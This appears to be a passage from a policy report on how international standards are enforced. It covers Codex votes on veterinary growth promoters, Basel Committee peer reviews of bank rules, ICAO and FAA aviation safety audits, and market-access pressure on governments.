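Two years later the Commission split over guidelines for inspecting food imports and exports. Some delegations wanted a different title to avoid unexpected consequences at the WTO, whose representative replied that titles would probably make no difference. The Commission adopted the guidelines by 46 votes to 16, with seven abstentions. The United States had opposed any delay on hormones, but this time it protested that members had not had time to study the effect on their own laws, according to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's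 report. Chile, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates backed the protest.

This is evidence that delegations worried more about the law, though it doesn't show how many lawyers they brought. The effect on the speed of decisions is easier to see, at least for drugs that make animals grow faster or give more milk.

Bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that raises milk yields, is the longest-running case. In 1995 the Commission put off a decision on residue limits for BST by 33 votes to 31, with six abstentions, and in 1997 it suspended consideration by 38 to 21, with 13 abstentions. European governments argued that consumers opposed the hormone and that the Commission should weigh factors besides science. Governments on the other side wanted the limits adopted to prevent new trade barriers. In 2015 the Commission again declined to adopt them after what DairyReporter's *Consensus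 not reached by Codex on rBST standard* (2015) called a "mammoth debate", even though JECFA had by then assessed the hormone three times.

The Commission did adopt limits for ractopamine, a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The limits had been at the last of the Commission's eight steps since 2010, according to the American delegate's report (USDA (2012)). After the 2011 session failed to agree, a joint statement published by the USTR said that political considerations should not cloud the Commission's decisions. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote, and the EU asked for a secret ballot, as the United States had in 1995.

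The ractopamine limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions, according to the WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*. Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* explained that exporters had spent years seeking them because a Codex limit would make it easier for the United States and others to challenge bans elsewhere.

The EU did not change its position. Its food safety authority had found too little data to propose any limit and so could not rule out a risk to health, according to The Cattle Site's *EU Stands Firm on Ractopamine after Codex Decision* (2012). That October, in conclusions reproduced by the pig industry site 3tres3 (2012), EU ministers formally regretted that the Codex Commission had adopted an international standard by a margin of two votes. Alemanno and Capodieci, in *Testing the Limits of Global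 Food Governance*, expected ractopamine to set off "another endless transatlantic trade dispute". The WTO has not since ruled on it.

Zilpaterol, another growth promoter for cattle, took a similar course. In November 2022 the Commission voted to advance the limits, but not to waive its rules and adopt them immediately (University of Reading, 2022). It adopted them the next year, also by vote (Food Safety News, *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter*, 2023).

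The Codex kept approving standards after trade law gave them force. The list of final texts approved in 1995 has more than 50 entries, from frozen squid to couscous, and only a handful of subjects led to votes. Europe and the United States were already arguing about hormones used as growth promoters in the 1980s, before the WTO existed. But trade law made Codex votes matter more. Before 1995 a government that lost a vote could ignore the result, but afterwards the other side could cite it in litigation, so it became worth spending years to block a limit or to force one through.

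### Whether national laws moved

Nobody seems to have measured systematically how far national food laws have moved towards the Codex since 1995. Under Article 12.4 of the SPS Agreement, a committee of all WTO members was to list the international standards with a major effect on trade, and each country was to indicate which ones it applied to imports and explain why it did not apply the rest. A complete list would largely answer the question, but the committee appears never to have produced one. The Commission later dropped the procedure by which governments notified their acceptance, so there is no newer figure to replace the old 10%. The closest substitute is the Codex survey for 2023, which measured familiarity with the texts rather than the content of national law.

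Individual cases give mixed evidence. Taiwan had refused beef with any trace of ractopamine, and the United States had pressed it for years to relent. Opposition parties had wanted to wait for the Codex decision. The day after the Codex vote, *Opposition urged to change stance on US beef imports* (Shih, 2012) reported that the government was urging them to reconsider, now that an international standard existed. Later that month the legislature cleared the way for residues in beef. Taiwan belongs to the WTO but not to the Codex. Its government probably already wanted to relent, and the standard gave it an argument to use at home.

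The EU changed its sardine rule but not its rules on hormones or ractopamine. Codex limits could enter EU law with less dispute where the EU had no strong view of its own. The British minister who defended the hormone ban in 1995 also explained that the EU took Codex limits into account when setting its own limits for veterinary drugs.

A small country that copies a Codex limit gets a scientific assessment it could not afford to carry out and a presumption that it complies with trade law, which protects it from complaints. A rich country has its own scientists and can defend its own limit. One would therefore expect poorer importers to follow the Codex most closely, at least in their written law, and large markets to depart from it where their voters care about the issue. The cases fit that expectation, but they are too few to confirm it.

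### Trade law without an appeal court

The threat of losing a WTO case has weakened since December 2019, when the Appellate Body was left with too few members to hear appeals. The United States had blocked new appointments, arguing that the tribunal exceeded its powers. WTO members adopt a panel's report almost automatically, because only a consensus against it can stop them, but they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. A losing government can now prevent adoption by appealing to a tribunal that has no members, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void". The report then has no legal effect, so the government faces no deadline for changing its rule and no authorised retaliation.

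Without an Appellate Body, the hormones case would probably have stopped when the EU appealed in 1997, and no arbitrator would have set a figure of $116.8 million. The United States might have raised its tariffs anyway, without permission. Higher tariffs from Peru would have had little effect, because losing sales there would barely have affected the EU. The lack of an Appellate Body therefore hurts small exporting countries most, since a ruling was their main way of putting pressure on a large market.

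Several parts of the system still work without an appeal court. A government planning a food rule that differs substantially from the Codex and is likely to affect trade significantly must notify other WTO members early enough for them to comment. Those members can demand reasons under Article 5.8 and raise the matter in the SPS Committee, where members have brought hundreds of complaints, known as specific trade concerns, since 1995. The committee decides by consensus, so it cannot rule against anyone. But a regulator has to explain its rule to its trading partners, often before the rule is final, when it is easier to change.

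Panels also continue to hear cases, and some governments accept the rulings when they lose. In 2022 Costa Rica lost a case under the SPS Agreement over its restrictions on Mexican avocados and did not appeal.

In 2020, a group of WTO members set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement to replace the missing appeals tribunal for disputes among themselves. They agree in advance to send appeals to arbitrators whose decision is final. The EU, China, Canada, Brazil, Australia and Japan take part, but the United States does not. If the beef dispute began today, Canada could still get a binding ruling in its case against the EU, but the EU could block the American case by appealing, because there would be no tribunal to hear the appeal.

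## Peer review and audits: how states are graded

The Basel Committee and ICAO examine their members on a schedule and publish the results, whereas a trade dispute begins only when one government complains about another. The Basel Committee's reviewers compare a member's banking rules with the agreed text. ICAO's auditors also check whether a state actually licenses and inspects its airlines and airports. Neither body can punish a poor result, so the effect of that result depends on who reads it.

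### How the Basel Committee reviews a member

The Basel Committee set up the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) in 2012. Each member first reports which standards it has turned into rules and when its banks must apply them. The Committee publishes the answers on a colour-coded dashboard.

The Basel Committee reported that, by the end of September 2026, three quarters of member jurisdictions had published all their rules for the final part of Basel III and 47% had brought all of them into force. The agreed date was January 2023. These shares fit a count of 19 jurisdictions, which treats the EU as one and leaves out Russia, whose entry in the data dates from 2021. On that count, 47% is nine jurisdictions.

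The revised rules on credit risk and operational risk were in force in around 85% of jurisdictions, but those on market risk (losses from changes in market prices) were in force in only a little over 40%. The market risk rules seem to be holding up most of the jurisdictions that haven't finished, and they took effect in only one more jurisdiction over the preceding year. Nearly all members say their banks must apply all the revised rules by April 2027.

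The dashboard shows whether a rule exists, not whether it matches the standard. Officials from other members check that in a separate review, which takes about a year. The Basel Committee's *RCAP Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The member compares its own rules with the standard and submits the result. The Committee's secretariat picks assessors who are independent of that member, typically six for a review of risk-weighted assets, plus a senior official to lead them.
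2. The team leader and the member agree which standards to cover and which banks to use as a sample. The sample normally holds at least 60% of the relevant banking assets.
3. Two assessors take each area. One flags every passage that is not clearly compliant, and the other removes differences of wording that lead to the same outcome.
4. The team asks the member to explain the remaining deviations and to supply data from the sample banks. It may also meet bankers without their regulators in the room.
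5. The team drafts a report with proposed grades, and the member comments. The member can still change its rules until a cut-off date roughly three months before publication.
6. A separate review team of three or four people checks the draft. The Committee then approves the report by consensus. The member under review may speak at that meeting but has no part in the decision.

The Committee publishes the report together with the member's response.

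Assessors grade a deviation mainly by its effect on banks' reported ratios. Suppose a bank has 8 million dollars of capital and assets that the Basel rules would weight at 100 million, which gives a ratio of 8%. If its government allows a lower weight for loans to small firms, and this cuts the weighted total to 80 million, the bank reports 10%. The assessors would work out this gap for each sample bank and judge whether it threatens financial stability or gives the country's banks an unfair advantage. They would also ask whether a deviation that is harmless now could matter within three years.

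| Grade | Combined effect of the deviations | EU components, 2014 | US components, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | None | 8 | 7 |
| Largely compliant | Limited | 4 | 4 |
| Partially non-compliant (called "materially non-compliant" until 2025) | Significant | 1 | 2 |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the member has not adopted the standard | 1 | 0 |

Assessors grade each component of a standard and give the member an overall grade, which should normally be no more than one step above its lowest component grade. They accept rules stricter than the standard as compliant but may not use them to offset weak rules elsewhere.

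Members also have a reason not to delay a review by leaving their rules unfinished. A member that has not published final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028 will appear as non-compliant on the Committee's website until it does. This could well happen to a member that delays as long as the United States has.

### The grades of December 2014

The Basel Committee published its reviews of both EU and American capital rules on 5 December 2014. *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* (2014) graded the EU materially non-compliant overall. The Committee graded the United States largely compliant. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* (2014) pointed out that the other seven jurisdictions with published reviews, including China, Japan and Switzerland, had all received the top grade.

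The EU's worst grade was for its rules on derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that a contract loses value because the other party has become less creditworthy, but EU law exempted contracts with public bodies and non-financial companies. EU law also allowed low risk weights for loans to governments and small firms, which led to the second poor grade. According to Bruegel, EU legislators had changed the rules to favour bank lending to governments and companies.

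The American deviations instead came from the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the crisis, which barred regulators from referring to ratings from credit rating agencies. Parts of the Basel text relied on those ratings, so American regulators had to use another method and received two materially non-compliant grades for it.

Officials from competing jurisdictions did much of the grading. A Canadian regulator led the review of the EU. A Swiss regulator led the review of the United States, and five of the seven other members of that team came from EU institutions or governments. Bruegel judged the process rigorous and balanced, even though reviewers could have used it to hurt a competitor. The EU came out worse than the United States, so it is hard to argue that European officials tilted the results in their favour.

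Published grades understate what the reviews achieve because a member can correct its rules before the cut-off date. The Basel Committee reported in 2014 that many members had already amended their rules after seeing the findings. Each report lists the changes, but a member that corrects many provisions in the final months can receive the same grade as one that had nothing to correct.

A member can also improve its grade by argument. In a preliminary review in 2012, the assessors found the EU's draft definition of capital materially non-compliant. In 2014 they graded it largely compliant, although the departures remained. Bruegel inferred that EU negotiators had persuaded the assessors that the effect was smaller than first thought.

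In its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), the European Commission called the programme a welcome contribution and pointed out that only the EU applied rules designed for large international banks to all of its banks, 8,000 in total. Leaders of the main groups in the European Parliament were angrier. They said the Basel Committee worked "without legitimacy and without any transparency" and could not change decisions that European institutions had made democratically.

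Members report later changes to their rules and can ask for a new grade. The Basel Committee reassessed Japan's capital rules in 2016 and Mexico's liquidity rules in 2023, but it lists no reassessment of EU or American capital rules since 2014. It expects to publish its reviews of the final Basel III rules on risk-weighted assets in both jurisdictions in the second quarter of 2029, more than eleven years after it issued the main standard.

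### How ICAO audits a state

ICAO launched its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme in 1999, after a rise in accidents. Its auditors examine how governments oversee their airlines, not the airlines themselves.

The auditors work from a list of protocol questions, which ICAO derives from the Chicago Convention, the SARPs and its guidance. The 2020 edition, which ICAO used from 2022 to 2024, had 790 questions in eight areas:

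- legislation and regulations
- the organisation of the civil aviation authority
- personnel licensing and training
- aircraft operations
- airworthiness
- accident investigation
- air navigation services
- aerodromes

The questions also correspond to eight "critical elements" of an oversight system, which run from having an aviation law to resolving safety problems.

A state must show evidence for each answer. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditors record a finding and mark the question "not satisfactory". There is no partial credit. The effective implementation score is then:

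effective implementation (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A state with no aircraft manufacturers, for example, might have 750 applicable questions and score 80% by answering 600 of them satisfactorily. A question about whether a law exists counts as much as one about whether inspectors follow up a dangerous fault, so ICAO also calculates separate scores for the questions on implementation and for those with the greatest bearing on safety.

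The average score rose from 62.47% to 68.67% in the ten years to the end of 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. The average covers only the 159 of 193 member states that ICAO had examined under its current method. ICAO had never audited six states, including Somalia, South Sudan and Yemen, so the true world average may be lower.

After an audit, the state draws up a corrective action plan and submits evidence as it carries out the plan. ICAO can check new laws and procedures from its headquarters. For other questions, it sends a team on a shorter visit, called a coordinated validation mission, which focuses on findings from the previous audit. The score changes whenever ICAO changes the status of a question.

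Auditors raise a significant safety concern when a state's oversight is too weak to ensure that operators apply the relevant ICAO standards. A concern does not necessarily mean that a particular airline or airport is unsafe. ICAO sends the detailed findings to every member state, so each can take any action it thinks necessary, and flags the audited state on the public website where anyone can compare scores.

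The main practical limit is the number of audits. *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, reports that ICAO carried out 20 audits and other activities in 2025, while seven more were postponed. ICAO identified 2,862 findings that year and closed 985. At 20 activities a year, reaching every member once would take almost ten years, and many of those activities are not full audits. A score can therefore be many years old. The official who now runs the programme sees a need to consider a time limit on old results, but ICAO has not decided on one.

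### Nigeria's score

Nigeria shows how a state can use an audit to improve its score. ICAO audited the country in August and September 2023 and gave it 70.12%. The government analysed the causes of the shortcomings and wrote corrective action plans, which ICAO approved. In March 2026 ICAO's regional office sent a team to help Nigeria prepare, and a regional safety organisation, BAGASOO, provided experts.

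An ICAO validation mission visited Nigeria from 15 to 22 April 2026. At the closing briefing, Nigeria's safety score was 91.45%, still subject to checks at ICAO, according to the Nigerian Civil Aviation Authority's *Nigeria Records 91.4% in Aviation Safety Rating as ICAO Concludes ICVM Audit* (2026). The world average that month was 70.4%. By November, Nigeria's score was 91.30%, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Scores 91.30 Percent in Icao Safety Audit As Keyamo Commends Nama* (2026).

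The improvement seems substantial, but the score comes from a validation mission, which concentrates on old findings rather than auditing the whole system again. After this mission, the ICAO team also raised a significant safety concern, which Nigeria has since resolved. A state can score above 90% and still have a gap serious enough for ICAO to warn every other government.

The score also doesn't guarantee that the improvement will last. In August 2026 the head of Nigeria's aviation regulator warned that a cut in its share of aviation revenue could weaken its oversight (Suleiman, 2026, *NCAA cautions against further cut in aviation funding*). In October aviation workers alleged that the regulator had failed to carry out approved staff training (Babalola, 2026, *Safety Concerns Grow As NCAA Halts Critical Training For Aviation Workers*). If the allegation is true, the failure concerns the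 same capacity that ICAO's questions on qualified staff are meant to test.

### Who reads the grades

Ministers follow these scores closely. Nigeria's aviation minister, Festus Keyamo, presented the country's 91.30% score as a success for the government, and told agencies to resolve the remaining questions on air navigation and raise the score to at least 99% (Omobola (2026), in *Keyamo pushes for 99% ICAO safety rating, tasks NAMA, NCAA*). A published score gives ministers a target and helps regulators argue for bigger budgets. It also gives officials a reason to work on whichever questions are easiest to resolve.

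Foreign regulators read the findings to decide whether to trust a state's licences and certificates. They all learn of a significant safety concern at the same time, and some may restrict the state's airlines in response.

Investors and rating agencies are an important audience for reviews of bank rules. After the 2014 grade, the rating agency Fitch noted that the EU would have to change its main banking regulation to fix the major problems. Fitch thought full compliance would be difficult but would help restore investors' confidence in risk-weighted assets, according to The Global Treasurer's *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch* (2014). Investors who know that a country's rules are lax can discount the ratios its banks report, and the review helps them do this by publishing the deviations and their estimated effect.

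Other members of the Committee read the grades too, and a poor one can weaken a government's position in the next negotiation. As a senior policymaker quoted by Bruegel put it, "compliance is influence". The EU had criticised American delays over Basel II, the previous accord, and found this harder once its own grade was worse. But this loss of standing was not enough to make the EU rewrite the rules in question, at least not quickly.

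The effect of the grades on behaviour is hard to measure. In ICAO's comparison of successive audits over ten years, 50 scores rose by an average of 20.76 points and 39 fell by an average of 15.34, for an overall average gain of 4.94. ICAO takes this as evidence that auditing improves oversight. That may be right, but states choose when to request some visits, and there is no group of unaudited states for comparison. Fatal accidents have also fallen well below the level ICAO projects from pre-1999 rates, but ICAO credits better technology and other measures as well as the audits.

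### IMF and World Bank assessments of supervision

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, not the Basel Committee's reviewers, judge how well a country's supervisors do their job. They do this through the Financial Sector Assessment Program, which they began in 1999 after the Asian financial crisis. The IMF normally works alone in rich countries and with the World Bank in poorer ones.

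Their assessors use the Basel Committee's 29 Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision. These cover, for example, whether supervisors are independent of politicians, have the power to make banks act, and inspect them thoroughly. Assessors read laws and inspection files, interview officials and bankers, and grade each principle on a four-step scale. The same visit normally includes a study of how the financial system would cope with a severe shock. The IMF requires countries whose financial sectors matter most to the rest of the world to undergo the stability part of the programme at regular intervals. Other countries choose whether to take part. A government can decline to publish the detailed grades.

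These assessments come closer to measuring actual practice than the RCAP does, but a good grade is not strong evidence that banks are safe. *Basel Core Principles and Bank Soundness* (2010), by Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, economists at the World Bank and the IMF, compared the grades with the riskiness of more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries and found no robust relationship. One possible reason is that assessors can see a supervisor's formal powers more easily than its willingness to use them.

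### Compliance on paper

Once a country's regulation matches the Basel standard, reviewers are not expected to check that banks apply it. Switzerland received the top grade for its capital rules in 2013. In March 2023 the Swiss authorities announced that Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, met its capital and liquidity requirements, and four days later they arranged its emergency sale to UBS. The review was right about the Swiss rules, but it was not designed to predict such a failure.

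ICAO's audits do test what happens in practice, and they show a wide gap between states' laws and their enforcement. The table gives average scores from ICAO's data for four of the eight critical elements at the end of 2024.

| Element | All audited states | Europe and North Atlantic | Western and Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 78.3% | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Detailed regulations | 74.9% | 77.2% | 77.8% |
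| Continuing inspection of licence holders | 63.1% | 76.8% | 48.5% |
| Resolving safety problems | 57.1% | 70.5% | 35.7% |

Western and Central African states score about as well as European states on written rules but half as well on resolving safety problems. The African region's average for aviation law rose by almost 15 points in ten years, twice as much as its average for resolving safety problems. Part of the difference may come from the audit method, since ICAO can verify a new law from its headquarters but has to visit a state to see its inspectors at work. Still, the difference is what one would expect if states find it easier to write rules than to enforce them.

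Such a gap does not prove bad faith, since a government may adopt a full set of regulations hoping to hire inspectors later. But research on banking suggests that other governments adopt rules mainly for their effect on outsiders.

Daniel Ho's *Compliance and International Soft Law* (2002) tested whether domestic politics and institutions could explain why some countries implemented the 1988 Basel accord and others did not. It covered 107 countries, far more than had a seat on the Basel Committee. This kind of comparison can show which countries adopt a standard, but not how strictly their supervisors apply it afterwards.

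Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008) examines that problem in Indonesia, Malaysia, South Korea and Thailand after the Asian crisis. Foreign lenders and the IMF wanted these countries to adopt international financial standards. Walter found much of what he called "mock compliance", in which a government formally adopts a standard but banks or firms go on behaving differently. He argued that it was most likely where real compliance would cost local businesses a lot and was hard for outsiders to verify.

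*The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), by Emily Jones and her co-authors, presents eleven case studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America. Many regulators adopted parts of the newer Basel accords even though the rules were complicated and designed for large international banks. Some wanted to reassure foreign investors, while others wanted the respect of fellow regulators or were following the advice of the IMF and the World Bank. The chapter on Angola takes its title from a Portuguese expression, "for the English to see", meaning something done for show.

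An invented example shows why a government might pass a Basel law without enforcing it. Passing the law costs 1, enforcing it costs another 3, and the confidence of foreign investors is worth 5. If investors can see only the law, a government gains 4 by passing it without enforcing it, and 1 by doing both. If an auditor reports on enforcement and investors believe the auditor, a government that doesn't enforce the law loses 1, while one that does still gains 1. A review that checks only the text of the law still leaves governments an incentive to pretend to comply, and may strengthen it by certifying the law.

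ICAO is trying to make its audits harder to pass with paperwork alone. It added questions, effective August 2026, on how airlines and other firms manage safety risks. It also says it trained more than 110 auditors to tell the "formal existence of processes" from their meaningful use. It is not yet clear whether auditors can do this consistently in a short visit.

### The bankers' complaint

Bankers have a different objection to reviews of the text. In *Modernizing the Basel Committee's RCAP* (2025), Hugh Carney of the American Bankers Association argues that reviewers penalise countries even when their overall requirements are stricter than the standard. His main example is securitisations, bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices. American regulators adopted a method that avoids credit ratings and, by their own analysis, requires more capital on average than the Basel method.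 The Committee still marked the United States down for it. American banks also face stress tests and extra capital charges that most foreign banks do not, and Carney wants reviewers to count these towards compliance.

In its defence in 2014, the European Commission had said that all 20 banks in the EU review held more capital than required (Mondaq's *The Basel Committee Assesses the EU Implementation of the Basel Capital Framework*).

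The Basel Committee addressed part of this complaint in its November 2025 handbook. Assessors are to look for differences of substance, check whether a difference in wording changes the outcome, and estimate its effect on real banks. The review team must give an opinion on whether the assessors have done so. But the Committee kept the rule that strict requirements in one place cannot make up for weak ones in another.

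There are good reasons for that rule. If capital rules understate the risk of one kind of asset, banks have an incentive to buy more of it, however much capital they must hold overall. An average can also hide individual securities for which the American method requires less capital than Basel does. And a government can remove its extra requirements later. Carney's association wants the United States to roll many of them back, and he concedes that there would be less need to reform the reviews if that happened.

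Carney makes a stronger case that the reviews should pay more attention to outcomes. The Basel Committee says the part of the RCAP that compares individual banks' ratios cannot cover the revised rules until members have fully implemented them.

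## Market access: how large markets make others comply

ICAO and the Basel Committee can give a country a poor grade publicly but cannot punish it. A government with a large market can keep that country's firms out, or stop them from growing there, until their home government improves. Under one such market access condition, Mexican airlines can add flights to the United States only while American officials judge that Mexico's aviation regulator meets ICAO standards, so even a well-run airline cannot add them if the regulator falls short.

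Sanctions also close markets, but they punish a government for its conduct, often in war or foreign policy, and that government cannot usually end them by improving its safety oversight. Sanctions and safety measures can be hard to tell apart. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered Russia's safety rating. It said Russia did not comply with ICAO standards but gave no specific reasons, according to AVweb's *FAA Downgrades Russia Air Safety Rating*. The downgrade had little effect on Russian airlines because the United States had already closed its airspace to them.

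A market access condition lets an importing country act against an exporting country whose rules are too lax, without first winning a case. WTO complaints work in the opposite direction, with an exporting country objecting that an importing country's rules are too strict, as the United States did over hormone-treated beef.

Firms may also follow a large market's rules when nobody has pressured their government. A fruit grower who sells both at home and in Europe may keep the whole harvest within the EU's pesticide limits because handling two harvests separately would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. It can spread a standard among firms even if their governments change nothing.

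### When a state gives way

A simple rule describes the choice that a market access condition gives a government. The state adopts the standard when

s × L > C

A state adopts the standard once sL exceeds C, where s is the share of its foreign business in markets that make the standard a condition of access, L is what it would lose if every foreign market shut its firms out, and C is the cost of complying. If L is 100 and C is 30, the state adopts the standard once more than 30% of its foreign business is in those markets.

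States that adopt a standard to keep access to a large market often have a reason to make it a condition of access to their own. Their firms now pay for compliance and do not want rivals from laxer countries to undercut them at home. A requirement set by one large market can therefore spread from country to country.

In an invented example, a large market called Arcia sets the condition first, and four other countries each have an L of 100 and a C of 30. The table shows how the percentage of each country's foreign business in markets with the condition changes as more countries adopt it.

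| Country | Arcia alone | Arcia and Belmar | Plus Corvia | Plus Doria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belmar | 40: adopts | | | |
| Corvia | 25 | 45: adopts | | |
| Doria | 15 | 25 | 50: adopts | |
| Estia | 5 | 15 | 20 | 25: stays out |

Arcia's market is large enough to make only Belmar comply. Corvia would refuse if it risked losing only Arcia's market, but it complies rather than lose both Arcia's and Belmar's. Doria complies once Corvia has. Estia trades mostly with countries outside the group and never reaches 30%.

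This chain of adoption is easy to break. If Belmar did only 28% of its foreign business in Arcia, no country would follow Arcia in adopting the standard. If Belmar adopted the standard but kept admitting firms from everywhere, it would spread no further.

The rule also assumes that Arcia can tell whether Belmar complies. If Belmar thinks it has an even chance of getting away with not enforcing its law, its expected loss from cheating falls from 40 to 20, which is less than the 30 that compliance costs. A condition therefore needs some form of inspection. Real conditions also tend to close a market only partly, so L is smaller than it would be under a total ban.

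### The American rating of foreign aviation regulators

The FAA has run its International Aviation Safety Assessment programme since 1992. When a foreign airline applies for a US permit, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA whether the airline's home regulator can certify and supervise its international carriers. FAA officials normally visit the country and check the same eight critical elements of oversight that ICAO's auditors use. They then place the country in Category 1 if it meets ICAO standards, or Category 2 if it does not.

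Under a Category 2 rating, the country's airlines can continue existing flights to the United States but cannot add services or routes. American airlines may not sell seats on those airlines' flights under an American flight number (codesharing). The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico's Safety Assessment* (2021) lists these restrictions.

The FAA's safety rating makes ICAO standards harder to avoid than the Chicago Convention does. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013) calls the standards "presumptively binding" on ICAO members. A state can comply with the Convention by reporting that its rules fall below a standard, but doing so would probably not protect its rating, because the FAA assesses whether the state meets the standard.

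Three countries lost Category 1 and later regained it.

| Country | Downgraded | Restored | Time in Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 31 January 2014 | 8 April 2015 | 14 months |
| Mexico | 25 May 2021 | 14 September 2023 | 28 months |
| Thailand | 2015 | 22 April 2025 | Nearly ten years |

A warning can have an effect before any downgrade, as it did in India. In 2009 the FAA was concerned about severe understaffing at India's regulator. The Indian cabinet committed to recruiting more than 500 extra staff, and India passed its next audit, according to AviTrader's *FAA restores India's Category 1 aviation safety rating* (2015). The regulator then went through four directors general and lost its focus. FAA auditors came in September 2013 and returned that December to check what had changed, a minister told the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament (2014). The FAA downgraded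 India in January 2014. The US Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Foxx Announces Improved Aviation Safety Rating for India* (2015) announced the return to Category 1 and commended the Indian government for correcting the problems.

Mexico offers the best measure of how much a Category 2 rating hurts a country's airlines. Mexican airlines held 32% of the market between Mexico and the United States before the downgrade and about 27% in the first half of 2023, according to the news service Argus. They lost about a sixth of their share but were not shut out. Other things may have contributed, but one would expect a fall if only their competitors could open new routes. The FAA also helped Mexico to comply by sending experts several times under technical assistance agreements, according to its *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety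 Status* (2023).

Thailand took far longer, nearly a decade, to regain its rating. The FAA had lowered it partly because Thailand had too few technical officers, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). ICAO withdrew its own safety warning about Thailand in 2017, but the FAA did not begin the reassessment that restored Category 1 until November 2024. Thailand had resolved all 36 of the FAA's findings by March 2025, according to *Thailand Regains FAA Category 1 Status After Nearly a Decade* (2025), a statement from CAAT, the Thai regulator. Thai airlines had no direct flights to the United States for most of that decade, so they had little business there to protect, which fits the adoption rule. The rule predicts speed less well, since Mexico, whose airlines depend heavily on American routes, took twice as long as India.

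Japan and South Korea also restricted Thai airlines, stopping them from adding flights in 2015 after ICAO had found serious problems with Thailand's oversight. The Pattaya News' *Thailands Aviation Safety Rating Upgraded to Category 1 by FAA* (2025) reported that the FAA's upgrade would make it easier for Thai airlines to expand to countries such as South Korea.

Improvements can fade once a country regains its rating, and regulators seem to keep up their efforts best when they expect inspectors to return. After an American audit in October 2026, Mexico had until December to fix 21 gaps, or its airlines could again lose the right to add US flights, according to The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026). Mexico keeps Category 1 until a final decision, which El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026) reported is due in February 2027.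 India was still in Category 1 when EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026) reported that the FAA would review it from 16 to 20 November.

The FAA presents the programme as a success, and regulators have probably improved, but its figures overstate how much. Two-thirds of the regulators it first assessed had deficiencies, but by 2022, 90% of rated countries were in Category 1, according to the Federal Register (2022), the US government's official journal. Since 2013, however, the FAA has removed countries from its ratings if their airlines have had no US flights or codeshares for four years and their regulators have little contact with it. Countries that give up on the American market therefore drop out of the statistics. In April 2025, Category 2 included Bangladesh and six small Caribbean states that share a regulator, according to the FAA's *International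 Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025). The Caribbean states, at least, have few airlines that could gain from an upgrade.

The FAA has also backed away from stricter enforcement. In 2022 it announced that it would freeze a country's US services as soon as it notified that country's regulator of a safety concern, before completing an assessment. After receiving questions about this and other changes, it suspended them and asked for public comments, according to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2024). The 2013 policy remains in force.

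### The EU air safety list

The EU can go further and ban airlines. Under a 2005 regulation, the European Commission publishes a list of airlines that may not fly to the EU, or may do so only under restrictions. Experts from the member states advise the Commission, which again judges airlines mainly against ICAO's standards. It can ban a single airline or every airline that a particular state has certified. The first list appeared in March 2006.

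In July 2007 the EU banned all of Indonesia's airlines, although none of them was flying to Europe at the time. The ban still mattered to Indonesia because the EU publishes its list of banned airlines for travellers, who may avoid a listed airline on routes outside Europe, and because Garuda, the national carrier, wanted to return to the European market. The Commission lifted the ban on Garuda and a few other airlines in 2009, and on the last Indonesian airlines in 2018.

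That exception was fair to Garuda, which had improved, but it probably reduced the pressure on the Indonesian government, because the airline with the most to gain in Europe no longer depended on the country's other airlines qualifying. An American rating applies to the whole country, so a strong airline cannot escape a poor rating unless its regulator improves. The EU's approach is fairer to individual airlines, but the American one gives the strongest airlines more reason to lobby for reform.

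### How London and New York brought in Japan

The first Basel accord came out of similar pressure. After several Latin American countries struggled to repay their debts in 1982, Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that this would put them at a disadvantage to foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which operated with less capital and were expanding quickly. In 1983 Congress told regulators to raise capital standards and to encourage other governments to do the same.

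Talks in the Basel Committee were moving slowly when American regulators and the Bank of England announced a joint proposal for measuring bank capital in January 1987. They supervised New York and London, where every large international bank needed to do business, and could demand the same standard from any foreign bank that wanted to open or expand in either city. The other members had to choose between negotiating a common rule and accepting one that two governments had written. By December 1987 the whole Committee, including Japan, had agreed on a draft, which became the accord of July 1988.

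Japan gave in, but it won a concession. Its banks held large portfolios of shares that had risen far above their purchase price, and its negotiators won the right to count 45% of those unrealised gains as capital. A bank that had paid 2 billion dollars for shares now worth 12 billion could add 4.5 billion to its supplementary capital, subject to an overall limit. In the adoption rule, the threat raised s and the concession lowered C. Because of the concession, the banks' capital fell when Japanese share prices collapsed after 1989.

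The threat was implicit, so nobody can say exactly how much it contributed. Supervisors in all the countries also wanted safer banks, and Japan had its own interest in a stable financial system. But agreement came within a year of the joint proposal, which suggests that the threat played some part.

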